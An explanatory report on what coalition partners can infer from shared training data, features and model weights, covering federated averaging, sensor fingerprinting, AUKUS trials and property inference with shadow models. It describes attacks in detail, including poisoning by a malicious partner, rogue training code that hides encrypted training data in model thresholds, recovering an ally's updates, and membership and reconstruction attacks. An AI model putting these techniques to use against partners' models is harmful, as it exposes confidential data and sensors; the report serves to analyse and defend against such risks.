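# Confidentiality and security risks of sharing training data or model weights between coalition partners

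## What coalition partners exchange and who can examine it

Military allies, government agencies and firms sometimes train an artificial intelligence (AI) system together because each holds only part of the data the system needs. These coalition partners can share their data, or keep it and share what a model has learned from it. Either way, the recipient may work out facts that the sender did not mean to disclose, including facts about the camera, radar, radio receiver or other sensor that recorded the data.

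Two allies might want to train a joint model that recognises military vehicles in aerial images. Each would gain from the other's images, but neither wants to disclose its sensors. One has a new camera whose resolution is secret, and the other has older cameras, some of them at sites it has never acknowledged. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece et al., 2019) describes a similar case, in which the United States, the United Kingdom and a fictional country named Kish work together. Allies on a peacekeeping operation often patrol adjacent regions, so their data differ, and a model trained on all of it could be much better. But very sharp images may show a partner what a new imaging technology can do, and some data reveal a sensor's location. A slow satellite link may also be unable to carry the images.

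### Why partners pool data

A recognition model tends to do badly on whatever its training examples leave out, and one country rarely has examples of everything. After a 2024 trial with Australia and the United Kingdom, the US defence official Kimberly Sablon said the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems "based solely on US operational data" (Australian Department of Defence, 2024).

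In *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), researchers at Sherpa.ai, a vendor of joint-training software, measured the gain from joint training. They split drone images labeled with seven military classes, including tanks, artillery and radars, unevenly among four simulated drones. They scored detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. The best of their small detectors averaged 0.47 when trained on one drone's images alone. It reached 0.73 when trained on all the images in one place, and 0.71 when the drones trained jointly without sharing their images. The researchers varied the targets each drone had seen but not the cameras, so the result may overstate what allies with different sensors could achieve.

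More data does not always help. Verma, Calo and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations*, a paper that the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored, approximate a model's precision *p* as

p = 1 − C₀ e^(−2Q(1−ν))

Here Q is the number of training examples, ν is the share that is noise, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the subject. Whether a partner gains from sharing depends on Q(1−ν), roughly the number of clean examples. Suppose a partner has 1,000 examples with 5% noise, or 950 clean ones. If an ally's data brings the total to 1,800 distinct examples with 10% noise, the clean count rises to 1,620 and the partner gains. If the ally's data is mostly duplicates and brings the total to only 1,050 with 12% noise, the clean count falls to 924 and the partner would have done better alone. The approximation holds only for small amounts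 of noise.

### The objects that change hands

Verma and colleagues distinguish two modes of cooperation. In data sharing mode, the partners send their data to one or more partners with enough computing power, who train the model. In model sharing mode, each partner trains on its own data and sends out the resulting model. Verma and colleagues recommend model sharing for data that are too large to move or that might reveal attributes of the equipment that collected them.

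Partners can share five kinds of object in these two modes. In the table, "weights" means the numbers that a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an answer.

| Object | What it contains | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The recordings themselves, with or without labels and metadata such as time and position | The partner that does the training, or all partners |
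| Features | A list of numbers that a model computes from each recording | The partner that trains a further model on them |
| Data summaries | A small set of representative points (a coreset) or a compressed description (a sketch) | The partner that does the training |
| Updates | The change in the weights that one partner's data produced during joint training | The server that combines the updates |
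| Finished weights | Everything the joint model has learned | All partners, and anyone who extracts the weights from a device |

Sharing models and sharing data overlap in practice, so a partner could agree to exchange "only the model" and still send out a description of its data. In the model-exchange system that Verma and colleagues built, each partner's software first reports statistics about its local data to the server. Some of their procedures also require a small sample of real records or a generator that produces synthetic ones.

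### Training, gradients and federated averaging

Training usually starts with random weights or the weights of an earlier model. The computer runs the model on a batch of labelled examples and calculates an error, which is larger when the model's answers are further from the labels. It then calculates each weight's gradient, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving each weight a short way against its gradient reduces the error. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 0.4 and the step size is 0.1, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46. The computer repeats this process over many batches.

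In federated learning, the partners train the model locally and exchange the results. The 2026 paper *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, which concerns chip designers and manufacturers with confidential designs, describes a round in four steps. A server selects the partners that will take part and sends them the current model. Each partner trains that model on its private data. The server then collects the results and combines them into a new joint model for the next round.

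The standard way to combine them is federated averaging:

w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

In this formula, w_k stands for the weights that partner k sends back, n_k for the number of examples partner k trained on, and n for the total number of examples across all partners. A partner with more data therefore has more influence.

Suppose ally A has 6,000 images and ally B has 2,000, and one weight starts the round at 0.50. Training on A's images moves it to 0.58, and training on B's moves it to 0.42. The server computes 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.54 and sends that value to both allies.

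With only two partners, each can work out the other's values from this average if it knows both image counts. Ally A knows its own value, 0.58, and receives the joint value, 0.54, so it can calculate (0.54 − 0.75 × 0.58) / 0.25 = 0.42, which is the value B sent. The same calculation works for every weight in the model. If a third ally joined, A could recover only the weighted sum of the other two contributions. Anyone who sees the counts also learns how many images each partner has collected.

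How much an update reveals also depends on how long a partner trains before sending it. After a single step of the simple kind above, anyone who knows the starting weights and the step size can recover the gradient by subtraction and division. After many steps, the update combines many gradients. The Sherpa.ai researchers ran ten rounds, and in each round every simulated drone went through its images ten times before sending an update.

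### Other ways to combine models, and what trust meant in 2019

Synchronized averaging requires all partners to use the same model design and keep pace with one another. Verma and colleagues proposed alternatives for coalitions that cannot do this. If partners can coordinate closely, they average their weights after each small batch. Otherwise, they train on all their data first and then average round-robin until the result converges.

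Neither method works well when the partners' data are very different. One remedy is to exchange a few real samples, which requires some willingness to share data. The other is to keep several models and add a selector that picks one based on where a new input falls. In the paper's three-partner example, there are five models: the three originals, one that fuses the first two, and one that fuses all three. This approach suits partners who refuse to share any records, but the selector's thresholds mark out the region that each partner's data cover, so anyone who can read them can also see where a partner has no data.

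The paper handles trust with acceptance rules. For example, a program might accept data with a certain label only from partners whose trustworthiness score exceeds a threshold. Other rules check quality, meaning how close the data are to the truth, and value, meaning how much the data would change the resulting model. These rules protect a partner from what it receives but don't limit what others can learn from what it sends. The paper presents model exchange as a solution for sensitive data and doesn't treat it as a possible leak.

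Other researchers were already worried about that leak. *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities* (Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta, 2019), a talk from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia the same year, described six ways to attack training data through the model.

### Four observers

An attacker's options depend largely on their access to the model. With white-box access, they have the weights and can inspect them, while with black-box access they can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs.

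A curious partner follows the agreed procedure but studies everything it receives. It has white-box access to the joint model after every round and to the finished version, and it can examine them for as long as it likes. In a coalition of two, it can also work out the other side's updates. Unlike most outsiders, it owns similar data from similar missions, which it can use to train shadow models. These are practice models with known training data, which an attacker uses to learn how a given property appears in weights or answers.

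A malicious partner has the same access but breaks the rules. It may poison the joint model by supplying altered data or updates that cause the model to malfunction. Poisoning that degrades a whole model usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, according to a catalogue of attacks by the US standards agency (NIST, 2025). Targeted poisoning changes the answers for only a few chosen inputs, so those figures may barely move.

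If the malicious partner also supplies the training software, it can hide training data in the model and retrieve it later. Kegelmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree, a simple model that compares inputs with a series of thresholds. The rogue code compresses and encrypts the training data, then writes the result as digits in the less significant places of the thresholds, so that 0.323750 becomes 0.329833, for example. Someone with white-box access can later read the digits back. Withholding the weights blocks this method, but the rogue code can instead add artificial training images whose labels encode the data, which the attacker can recover by querying the model for those labels.

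The coordinating server receives each partner's update separately in every round, unless the partners use secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. The server's operator is often not neutral. In Verma and colleagues' example, the United States hosts the server and is also one of the partners, and in the Sherpa.ai experiment, the vendor's platform averages the updates.

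The last observer is an outsider who captures a deployed copy of the model, for instance in a drone that has come down on the enemy's side of a front line. This observer never sees the updates, but has white-box access to the finished model if they can read the drone's memory. If protective hardware stops them, they may still be able to feed in images and record the outputs without limit. That may also be enough to learn how to fool the model, since according to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find inputs that a model gets wrong. Because the joint weights reflect every partner's data, a partner that guards its own drones well can still lose secrets through an ally's.

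### What an observer may infer

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training set, and it mainly threatens intelligence sources. A state that suspects someone of passing on photographs of one of its bases could test those photographs on a captured model. A positive result would suggest that the coalition had them and would narrow the search to people with access.

Property inference means inferring a fact about the training set as a whole, such as which sensor produced it. It threatens the secrecy of the sensor and can also expose gaps in a partner's coverage, such as having no night images or no images of a certain vehicle.

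Reconstruction means recovering training records, exactly or approximately, from weights or updates. Terrain and buildings in the background of a recovered image may reveal where the camera was. A close enough copy would also contain some of the traces left by the sensor.

Membership inference requires the attacker to already have the record in question, so it can only confirm suspicions, whereas reconstruction can produce something the attacker has never seen. Kegelmeyer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who uses a face recognition model and knows a person's name but not their face. The attacker starts from a blank guess and keeps adjusting the image until the model's confidence in that name rises from 0.10 to 0.85. The result is a representative face rather than a particular photograph, but that would be enough for some purposes.

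### Model exchange in the AUKUS trials

The best-documented military exchanges of this kind took place under the second pillar of AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which covers advanced technologies, including AI. At Upavon airfield in England on 28 April 2023, the three countries ran a surveillance trial that included "the interchange and use of AI models" on one another's drones, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2023). They also retrained models while the drones were in flight. Breaking Defense's *The AI side of AUKUS* reports that more than 70 people took part, and that mixed teams built the target-recognition models, updated them with new targets and shared the results. The British ministry described sharing AI "and the underpinning data", so the exchange evidently included data as well as model weights.

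Later trials extended the practice to other equipment. In December 2023, the UK government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* announced that British algorithms had processed data on US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes a US-led exercise in 2024 in which a joint team retrained AI and loaded it onto drones from each nation. Previously, "each nation used its own datasets to develop separate models", according to a participant quoted in GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous AI-enabled sensing systems*.

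In 2025 the work extended to submarine hunting. During Exercise Talisman Sabre that July, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft carried jointly developed algorithms that analyse data from the three nations' sonobuoys, which are floating acoustic sensors dropped into the sea, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). The department says the partners had tried the algorithms out in a US Navy exercise in March, and compared new versions against each other. A model that can handle all three nations' buoys was probably trained on recordings from all three, though the department does not say so explicitly.

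Coalition partners continued these exchanges in 2026, and they still shared raw data. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes a March experiment on Salisbury Plain with three strands, one of which was sharing AI training data among the AUKUS forces. In another strand, each British drone swarm sent the data it collected to a British server, which passed it straight on to American and Australian servers. In September the United Kingdom and the United States announced a further partnership on AI and autonomy, but Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) found no published timetable, budget or list of projects.

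It is less clear how much of this has reached routine use. Bryce Barros, a fellow of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warns in *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) that successful experiments do not by themselves get capabilities to military users. The announcements show that models and data passed between countries, but they omit details that matter for confidentiality: whether the recipients could read the weights or only run a sealed program, and who operated the servers on which the joint teams retrained the models.

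## What raw data and extracted features reveal about the collecting equipment

A recipient of raw data of the kind the AUKUS forces exchanged on Salisbury Plain can learn about the sensor as well as the scene. Some of the information is in the metadata, which the sender can delete. Some, such as the resolution, is visible in the recording itself, and the sender can't remove it without making the data less useful. The rest comes from tiny manufacturing defects in the sensor, which leave traces too faint to see. Sharing only features computed from the recordings may not avoid the problem, since experiments in medicine suggest that features preserve much of the same information.

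### Metadata and visible characteristics

Most sensors store metadata with each recording, such as the device's model, position and settings and the time of the recording. Satellite images come with especially detailed metadata. The DARPA-sponsored survey *Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (Abady, Cannas and colleagues, 2022) lists the satellite's type and position, how the image was processed and the data needed to place it on a map. An ally with a few months of these files could work out when each satellite was collecting and which places interested its owner.

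Deleting an image's metadata doesn't always hide the information it held, because some of it can be worked out from the image itself. Abady and colleagues suggest that investigators could check a satellite image by comparing its shadows with the sun's position at the stated time. Someone who recognises the place can also use the shadows to estimate the time.

Resolution is the easiest visible characteristic to measure. If a car 4.5 metres long covers nine pixels in an aerial image, each pixel covers half a metre of ground. Even if the sender enlarges the image before sharing it, the sharpness of the edges still shows roughly what the camera can resolve, because enlarging adds no detail. In video, the frame rate limits the speed of movement the sensor can follow, and the noise in the darkest areas shows how faint a signal it can detect.

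An image's wavelength bands can be enough to identify the sensor that recorded it. Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites, records 13 bands: four with pixels 10 metres wide, six with 20-metre pixels and three with 60-metre pixels. An image with that combination almost certainly comes from Sentinel-2. A secret sensor has no public description to match, but its bands would still hint at its purpose. For example, imagers with around 100 narrow bands are usually used to tell materials apart.

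A partner can blur its images or drop some bands before sharing them, but the ally may have wanted the fine detail and extra bands for training.

### Identifying a camera by its sensor noise

Small manufacturing variations make some pixels in an image sensor respond slightly more strongly to light than their neighbours. This pattern differs from sensor to sensor and stays the same from one picture to the next. Forensic scientists call it photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU) and use it to match photographs to cameras. Security researchers have also proposed using it to authenticate phone users, according to *Camera Fingerprinting Authentication Revisited*.

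The usual model of a recorded image is

I = I₀ + I₀K + Θ

Here I₀ is the image that a perfect sensor would have recorded, K is the pattern of sensitivity errors, with one value per pixel, and Θ is all other noise. A pixel with K = 0.01 records about 202 where the true brightness is 200 and about 101 where it is 100, so the trace is weakest in dark areas.

Kirchner and Johnson (2020), in *SPN-CNN*, describe the standard way to estimate K. The analyst takes a set of images from one camera and runs each through a filter that removes noise. Subtracting the filtered image from the original leaves a residual, W, which contains the sensor pattern along with random noise and some remnants of the scene. The analyst then combines the residuals from all the images, pixel by pixel:

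K̂ = Σ WₙIₙ / Σ Iₙ²

This formula gives more weight to brighter images, where the pattern is stronger. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200, 100 and 150 in three images, with residuals of 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Each image alone gives an estimate, and these are 0.0125, 0.005 and 0.01. The formula gives (500 + 50 + 225) / (40,000 + 10,000 + 22,500), or about 0.0107. As the analyst adds images, the random noise and the remnants of scenery tend to cancel out, while the sensor pattern remains. Pictures of a blank, evenly lit surface work best, but taking them requires access to the camera.

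To test whether a new image came from the same camera, the analyst extracts the image's residual and correlates it with K̂. A correlation above a chosen threshold counts as a match.

Kirchner and Johnson tested patches of 400 by 400 pixels from ten mobile devices. With the standard filter, the median correlation with the right camera ranged from 0.024 to 0.071 across devices. With the wrong camera, it was about 0.00001. Even a correlation of 0.05 is strong evidence of a match, because the patch contains 160,000 pixels. If the noise in each pixel is independent, chance typically produces correlations of around 1/√160,000, or 0.0025, which is a twentieth as large. In a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, chance correlations would be around 0.02, so small crops are much harder to match.

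Kirchner and Johnson also trained a neural network for each camera to extract its pattern from a single image. This raised the median correlation for the ten devices by about half on average. Such improvements matter to a coalition because members cannot take back data they have shared, and later methods may match images that current ones cannot.

A partner needs reference images to identify a particular camera. It might find them in press photographs from the same drone or in footage from a joint exercise. Without references, it could still group the shared images by sensor pattern and estimate how many cameras the ally has. If an image from an undisclosed site matched a camera the ally had used openly elsewhere, the partner would learn what equipment the site had.

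### How reliable camera matching is

*Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009) used more than a million Flickr images from 6,896 cameras of 150 models, enough to estimate how often the method produces false matches and misses true ones. In Kirchner and Johnson's view, extensive testing has shown that consumer cameras can be identified very reliably at scale.

Newer devices have made that conclusion less certain. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (2020) tested Flickr images from 45 smartphone models and 25 camera models. It used a common score that compares the highest correlation peak with the background level, and counted scores above the customary threshold of 60 as matches. The false positive rate was above 5% for many models from popular brands such as Huawei and Samsung. At 5%, a partner who compared one image with 100 unrelated cameras could expect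 about five false matches.

The researchers couldn't trace the errors to a single technology. They point to unusual shooting modes, proprietary features and processing specific to each model, and found that changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. A likely reason is that a phone's software leaves similar patterns in images from many phones of the same type. A match to the wrong device may still reveal the right make or model, which could be what the owner of a secret camera most wants to protect.

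*A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (2026), which tested 30 recent phones from three manufacturers, suggests that individual phones can still be identified if analysts compare the fingerprints appropriately. The dataset was small, though, and the results depended on which other cameras were in the comparison.

Processing can weaken the evidence in other ways. Compression discards faint, fine detail, including much of the sensor noise. Lens correction and electronic stabilisation move pixels, so the noise no longer lines up with the reference pattern. Combining several exposures can also interfere with matching. Analysts can partly compensate by realigning the image or, with video, by pooling many frames. Heavily compressed drone footage is still likely to be harder to match than uncompressed images, which are often better for training. These tests all used consumer devices, so error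 rates for military cameras could be higher or lower.

### What a radio recording contains

A recording of a radio signal contains traces of both the transmitter and the receiver. Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security*, write the recorded signal as

y(t) = R(h(τ,t) * F(x(t))) + n(t)

Here x is the signal the transmitter was supposed to send, and F is the distortion its imperfect components add. The channel h describes the path through the air. The asterisk means the receiver picks up a sum of delayed and weakened copies, because the signal bounces off objects. R is the distortion from the receiver's own components, and n is random noise.

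Most researchers in this field want to identify transmitters and treat R as a nuisance. For a coalition sharing recordings of enemy radios, R may be the secret, because it belongs to an ally's collection equipment.

One part of R comes from the receiver's oscillator, which sets the frequency it tunes to and is never perfectly accurate. The recording contains only the difference between the transmitter's error and the receiver's:

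Δf = Δf_tx − Δf_rx

If the transmitter runs 300 Hz above its nominal frequency and the receiver runs 100 Hz below, the signal appears 400 Hz too high. A partner can't separate the two errors from that recording alone. But the receiver adds the same 100 Hz to every signal it records, so recordings of several transmitters with known errors would reveal the receiver's error. That error is unstable because oscillators drift with temperature. Zhang and colleagues also recommend correcting the frequency offset before analysis, which removes this clue about the receiver.

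Another part of R comes from the mixer, which shifts the radio signal to a lower frequency and splits it into two branches. If the branches don't match perfectly, the recording also contains a faint mirror image of the signal, with its frequencies reversed. If the branches differ only in gain, the strength of the mirror image is half the difference between the gains, so gains of 1.02 and 0.98 would produce a mirror image at 2% of the signal's strength. Correcting the frequency offset doesn't remove the mirror image. Transmitters' mixers also add mirror images, so a partner would again need to compare several transmitters to isolate the receiver's contribution.

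The echoes in the channel also depend on where the transmitter and receiver were, so someone who knew the transmitter's position and the terrain could in principle narrow down the receiver's location.

Experiments suggest that receivers leave strong enough traces in the signals they record to affect models trained on those signals. In *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise WiFi transmitters using signals from two to five receivers, then tested them on signals from other receivers. With ordinary training, the models named the right transmitter only about 60% to 77% of the time, and accuracy tended to rise with more receivers in the training set. Pan and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to differences between receivers and propose a training method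 that depends less on those differences.

Some of the errors may have come from location, because each receiver was at a different point in the test room and channel corrections are imperfect. The researchers measured how well models identify transmitters, which is only indirect evidence of how often a partner could identify a receiver.

### Radar and satellite images

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves. Mandelli, Cannas and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding Local Manipulations on SAR Images*, model the whole system as a filter:

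image spectrum = scene spectrum × H

An image's spectrum describes how much coarse and fine detail it contains. The radar system preserves almost no detail above a cutoff frequency in each direction. According to Mandelli and colleagues, these cutoffs are easy to infer from the image because its spectrum drops steeply there. An ally who receives full-quality images could measure the radar's performance even if the sender had deleted the metadata. This works for complex images, which store both the phase and strength of each echo, but many radar products contain only the strength.

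Radar images also contain traces of the software that processed them. Abady and colleagues describe a neural network that extracts these traces and uses them to find areas that a forger has pasted into images from Sentinel-1, a European radar mission. For optical satellites, they describe a set of neural networks that can identify which satellite took a panchromatic (sharp greyscale) image. Other researchers used the same idea to find areas pasted in from another satellite's image. Their method scored 85.7% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, so even small patches of an image seem to contain some information about their origin.

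It's unclear how much of this concerns the sensors themselves. The researchers wanted to catch forgeries, which only requires showing that two parts of an image have different origins. Different satellites may also process their images differently, and a neural network could learn those differences without learning anything about the hardware. None of these results shows that an analyst could distinguish two radars of the same design.

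Abady and colleagues noted in 2022 that few researchers had studied satellite images in this way, and that those who had tended to use their own datasets, which makes the results hard to compare. Matching by sensor noise may also be difficult for satellite images, because the corrections that fit an image to a map move its pixels, much as stabilisation does in a phone.

### Sharing features instead of data

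A partner worried about these traces might keep its recordings and share only features. It would run each image through an encoder, a model that turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers or more, and send the lists to its ally for further training. These features can still reveal where a recording came from, even though they are much smaller than the images and encoders are usually not designed to identify sensors. Researchers have found this in medicine, where hospitals have similar reasons to share features.

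*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, August 2026) describes one such test. The researchers used 11 encoders to compute features for photographs of white blood cells from four public datasets. The equipment ranged from a commercial blood-cell imaging system to a smartphone paired with a microscope. They took 79 images of each of five cell types from each dataset so that a classifier couldn't exploit differences in the mix of cells. They then trained a linear classifier on 70% of the features and tested it on the rest.

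The classifier identified the source with a mean accuracy of 0.997, compared with 0.25 for guessing. It was less accurate at identifying the cell type, at 0.891. Even when all the images showed the same type of cell, its mean accuracy for the source was 0.990. This seems to be partly because each dataset's features have a slightly different average, which a linear classifier can easily detect.

The four sources that Sharma and Tapadiva call scanners also differed in laboratory, stain and preparation method. The experiment therefore shows that features identify the whole process that produced an image, but it doesn't isolate the scanner's contribution.

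Features extracted from brain scans can also reveal where the scans were collected. Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, studied functional MRI, which records brain activity over time. Using features from one public model, a classifier identified the correct site out of nine for 94.3% of people, but the correct diagnosis for only 66.7%. Harmonisation, a statistical correction for site differences, made site identification less accurate but did not remove all of the site information.

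The only site with a Philips scanner stood apart from the others, which suggests that hardware matters. However, a site in Beijing scanned people in three batches with identical scanners and settings, and the third batch formed the most distinct cluster. Something other than the scanner model or settings must have differed between the batches.

### Linking records and inferring attributes

Features can also expose the subject of a recording. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, October 2026) considers a hospital that releases features of its brain scans but not the scans themselves. The attacker has other scans, perhaps from another clinic, and computes their features with the same public encoder. For each set of features the hospital released, the attacker finds the most similar set in its own collection and guesses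 that both belong to the same person.

Bajar and colleagues tested five encoders, none of them trained to recognise people, on two datasets in which each person had several scans over time. With the most revealing encoder, the closest match was the right person for 99.4% of scans in a dataset of 69 people and 92.1% in a dataset of 150. Random guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time. With the least revealing encoder, 77.5% of matches were correct in the smaller dataset, but only 13.9% in the larger one.

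The researchers also trained classifiers to infer each person's sex from the features. The best reached balanced accuracies of 95.5% and 90.9% on the two datasets. Features from the encoder that was least useful for linking people still allowed accuracies of 88.5% and 86.3%, so a partner can't assume that features that hide one fact will hide another.

Other researchers had earlier reported matching patients from features of eye and chest images, but critics argued that near-identical images explained the matches. Bajar and colleagues reduced this risk by removing from the smaller dataset 185 repeat scans taken in the same session as another scan. They didn't test whether the features identify scanners.

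In a military version of the attack, an ally with its own photographs of an airfield might search a partner's features for a close match. A match would suggest that the partner had photographed the same place. Brain anatomy is unusually distinctive and stable, so the attack might work much less well on airfields.

### Why leaky features do not prove that weights leak

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) shows with two controls that the information identifying a scanner can come from the scans themselves, so these studies do not establish that the encoders learned to recognise scanners during training.

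Rahbar computed features for brain MRI scans of 546 people at six sites, using one model trained on brain scans, another trained on CT scans, and an untrained copy with random weights. A classifier then tried to identify the site from the features. Rahbar scored it with the formula

d = (a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where a is the accuracy averaged across sites and K is the number of sites. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. With six sites, an accuracy of 96% corresponds to a score of about 0.95.

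The untrained model's features scored 0.956, compared with 0.948 for the brain-trained model's and 0.926 for the CT-trained model's. Untrained models of two other designs also did well. In the second control, Rahbar shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 values instead of using a model. The classifier still scored 0.95 when predicting the site, but only 0.33 when predicting the person's sex.

Random weights contain no knowledge of any scanner, but the features they produce still carry information about the site because they depend on the input images, which differ between sites in properties such as brightness or contrast. As in the other studies, "site" includes the scanner, its settings and the people scanned. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis preserved at least 95% of the score, although unrecorded differences, such as how much people moved, could still contribute to it.

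The shrunken scans also show that this information is different from camera sensor noise. Shrinking an image that much would destroy a pixel-level noise pattern, but it barely affected how accurately sites could be identified. A classifier that recognises a site from coarse properties of its images may be unable to tell apart two identical sensors in the same place. These experiments don't show whether features preserve the noise pattern of an individual sensor.

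An encoder with weights w turns a recording x into features z = f(x; w). In these experiments, the researchers kept w fixed and compared features from different recordings. They found that someone who receives z can learn about the equipment and conditions that produced x, even if x was never in the encoder's training set. A partner who shares only w doesn't send any z from its recordings. To find out whether w discloses which sensors recorded the training data, researchers would need to train shadow models on data from different sensors.

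## What model weights reveal about the training set and its sensors

A recipient needs shadow models only for facts it can't find more easily. Some facts about the training data are in the model file, often because the model can't run without them. The recipient can learn others by testing the model.

### What a model file contains

An image model's first layer has separate weights for each wavelength band. If the layer has 64 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in eight bands, it contains 64 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 25,088 weights. Anyone who opens the file can see that there are eight bands, and can therefore tell that the images did not come from an ordinary colour camera, which has three.

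Some models accept only one image size. An input size of 640 by 512 pixels would suggest an infrared camera, because many infrared detectors have those dimensions. But developers often crop or shrink images to a standard size such as 224 by 224, which is weak evidence about the sensor.

Developers also usually rescale each band before training:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is a pixel's recorded value, μ is the band's average over the training set, and σ is its standard deviation. The recipient must prepare its own images the same way, so μ and σ normally come with the model. An average of 3,100 rules out an 8-bit camera, whose values stop at 255, and suggests at least 12 bits, which go up to 4,095. If μ and σ were copied from a public photograph collection, they would reveal nothing about a secret camera.

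Many networks also store running averages of the values that passed through their layers during training. A partner can run its own images through the model and compare the resulting averages with the stored ones. If they differ in the early layers, the owner's images probably differed from the partner's in brightness, contrast or noise.

A model for sound or radio needs inputs at the sampling rate its developers used, and that rate limits the range of frequencies the recordings can contain. At 4,000 samples per second, a recording can't represent sounds above 2,000 hertz. A digital radio receiver that stores two values per sample covers a band 20 megahertz wide at 20 million samples per second. The sensor may capture a wider range, because the owner may have lowered the rate before training.

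Some object detectors store anchor boxes, which are typical object sizes that the developers calculated from the training labels. If a tank detector has an anchor box 35 pixels long and the tanks are about 7 metres long, each pixel covers roughly 20 centimetres of ground.

A model's class list shows what its owner is looking for. A navy whose sonar model has a class for one type of submarine probably has recordings of it. Separate classes for two variants of a missile launcher suggest that the owner's images are sharp enough to tell them apart. Deleting the class names doesn't hide the number of classes, and a partner can recover many of the names by running its own labelled images through the model and noting which output is highest.

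A few kinds of model contain some of their training records, so anyone who shares the model also shares those records. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) points out that a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, consists of weights and a subset of its training examples.

### Testing what the model misses

Suppose an ally has 100 daytime and 100 night-time images of a missile launcher. The shared model finds the launcher in 95 of the daytime images but only 30 of the night-time ones. The model's owner may have had few night images, or launchers may be hard to see at night. The ally can check by training its own model on both kinds of image. If that model finds the launcher in 85 of the night-time images, a gap in the owner's data becomes the more likely explanation.

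A similar test can give a rough idea of resolution. Recognition models tend to work best on objects about as large, in pixels, as those in their training images. The ally can shrink its images step by step and see where accuracy peaks, although the peak will be flatter if the developers trained the model on randomly resized images. Models also often do worse on signals from unfamiliar receivers, so an ally could test recordings from several known receivers to see which give the highest accuracy.

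If an enemy captures a drone and finds that its model overlooks launchers under a certain kind of netting, they can use that netting without knowing why the model misses them.

### How property inference works

Some properties affect the weights without being listed in the file or showing clearly in the model's behaviour. Suppose an ally wants to know whether the images behind a partner's model had 10-centimetre or 30-centimetre pixels. Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned*, describe the usual procedure, which in this case would have four steps:

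1. The ally prepares two training sets from its own images, one with 10-centimetre pixels and one with the same images reduced to 30-centimetre pixels.
2. It trains many shadow models on each set. They have the same design as the partner's model but different random starting weights.
3. It trains a second classifier, called a meta-classifier, to tell from a shadow model's weights which set that model was trained on.
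4. It gives the partner's weights to the meta-classifier, which estimates how likely each pixel size is.

The ally doesn't need to understand how resolution affects the weights, as long as the effect is consistent and the partner's model is similar enough to the shadow models.

Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, define distribution inference as a game. A trainer picks one of two possible data distributions at random, trains a model on data drawn from it and gives the model to an attacker, who wins by identifying the distribution. Suri and Evans note that such attacks are hard to distinguish from the purpose of machine learning, which is to capture statistical properties of data. A tank detector has to contain information about what tanks look like, which is why partners share it, but training doesn't separate this information from facts about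 the camera.

In a coalition, an attacker learns about the partners' pooled data. With two partners, ally A can subtract its own contribution, as it can with averaged weights. If a share p of the pooled images has some property, and p_A of A's own images have it, the share among B's images is

p_B = (n p − n_A p_A) / n_B

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of images from each ally and n is the total. Suppose A contributed 6,000 daytime images and B contributed 2,000 images, and A infers that 10% of the pool are night images. All 800 of these must be B's, so they make up 40% of B's contribution. B supplied only a quarter of the pool, so an error of two percentage points in p becomes an error of eight points in p_B. A third partner would again leave A with only a combined figure, unless it could also examine each partner's updates.

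### The problem of neuron order

A meta-classifier that reads weights as a simple list runs into trouble, because the same network can be written in many different orders. Take a tiny network with two inputs and two neurons:

output = 3 s(2x₁ − x₂) − 2 s(0.5x₁ + 4x₂)

For example, one neuron in a layer might have the weights 2, −1 and 3, and another 0.5, 4 and −2. Each neuron applies a function to its weighted inputs, and the results are added. Swapping the neurons changes the order of the weights but not the output, because the sum is the same in either order. A layer of 128 neurons has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ possible orders. Since each shadow model starts from different random weights, a neuron that responds to a certain edge may be fifth in one model and ninetieth in another.

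Ganju (2018), in *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs*, a master's thesis, compared three ways round the problem. One was to sort and normalise the weights, another was to treat the network as a graph, and the third was to treat each layer as a set of neurons. The set method leaked the most information. It passes every neuron in a layer through the same small network, φ, and then combines the results. In its simplest form, for a model with two layers,

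answer = r(Σ φ₁(neuron), Σ φ₂(neuron))

The first sum covers the neurons in one layer, the second covers those in the other, and r is another network that turns the sums into an answer. Reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change its sum, so it doesn't change the answer.

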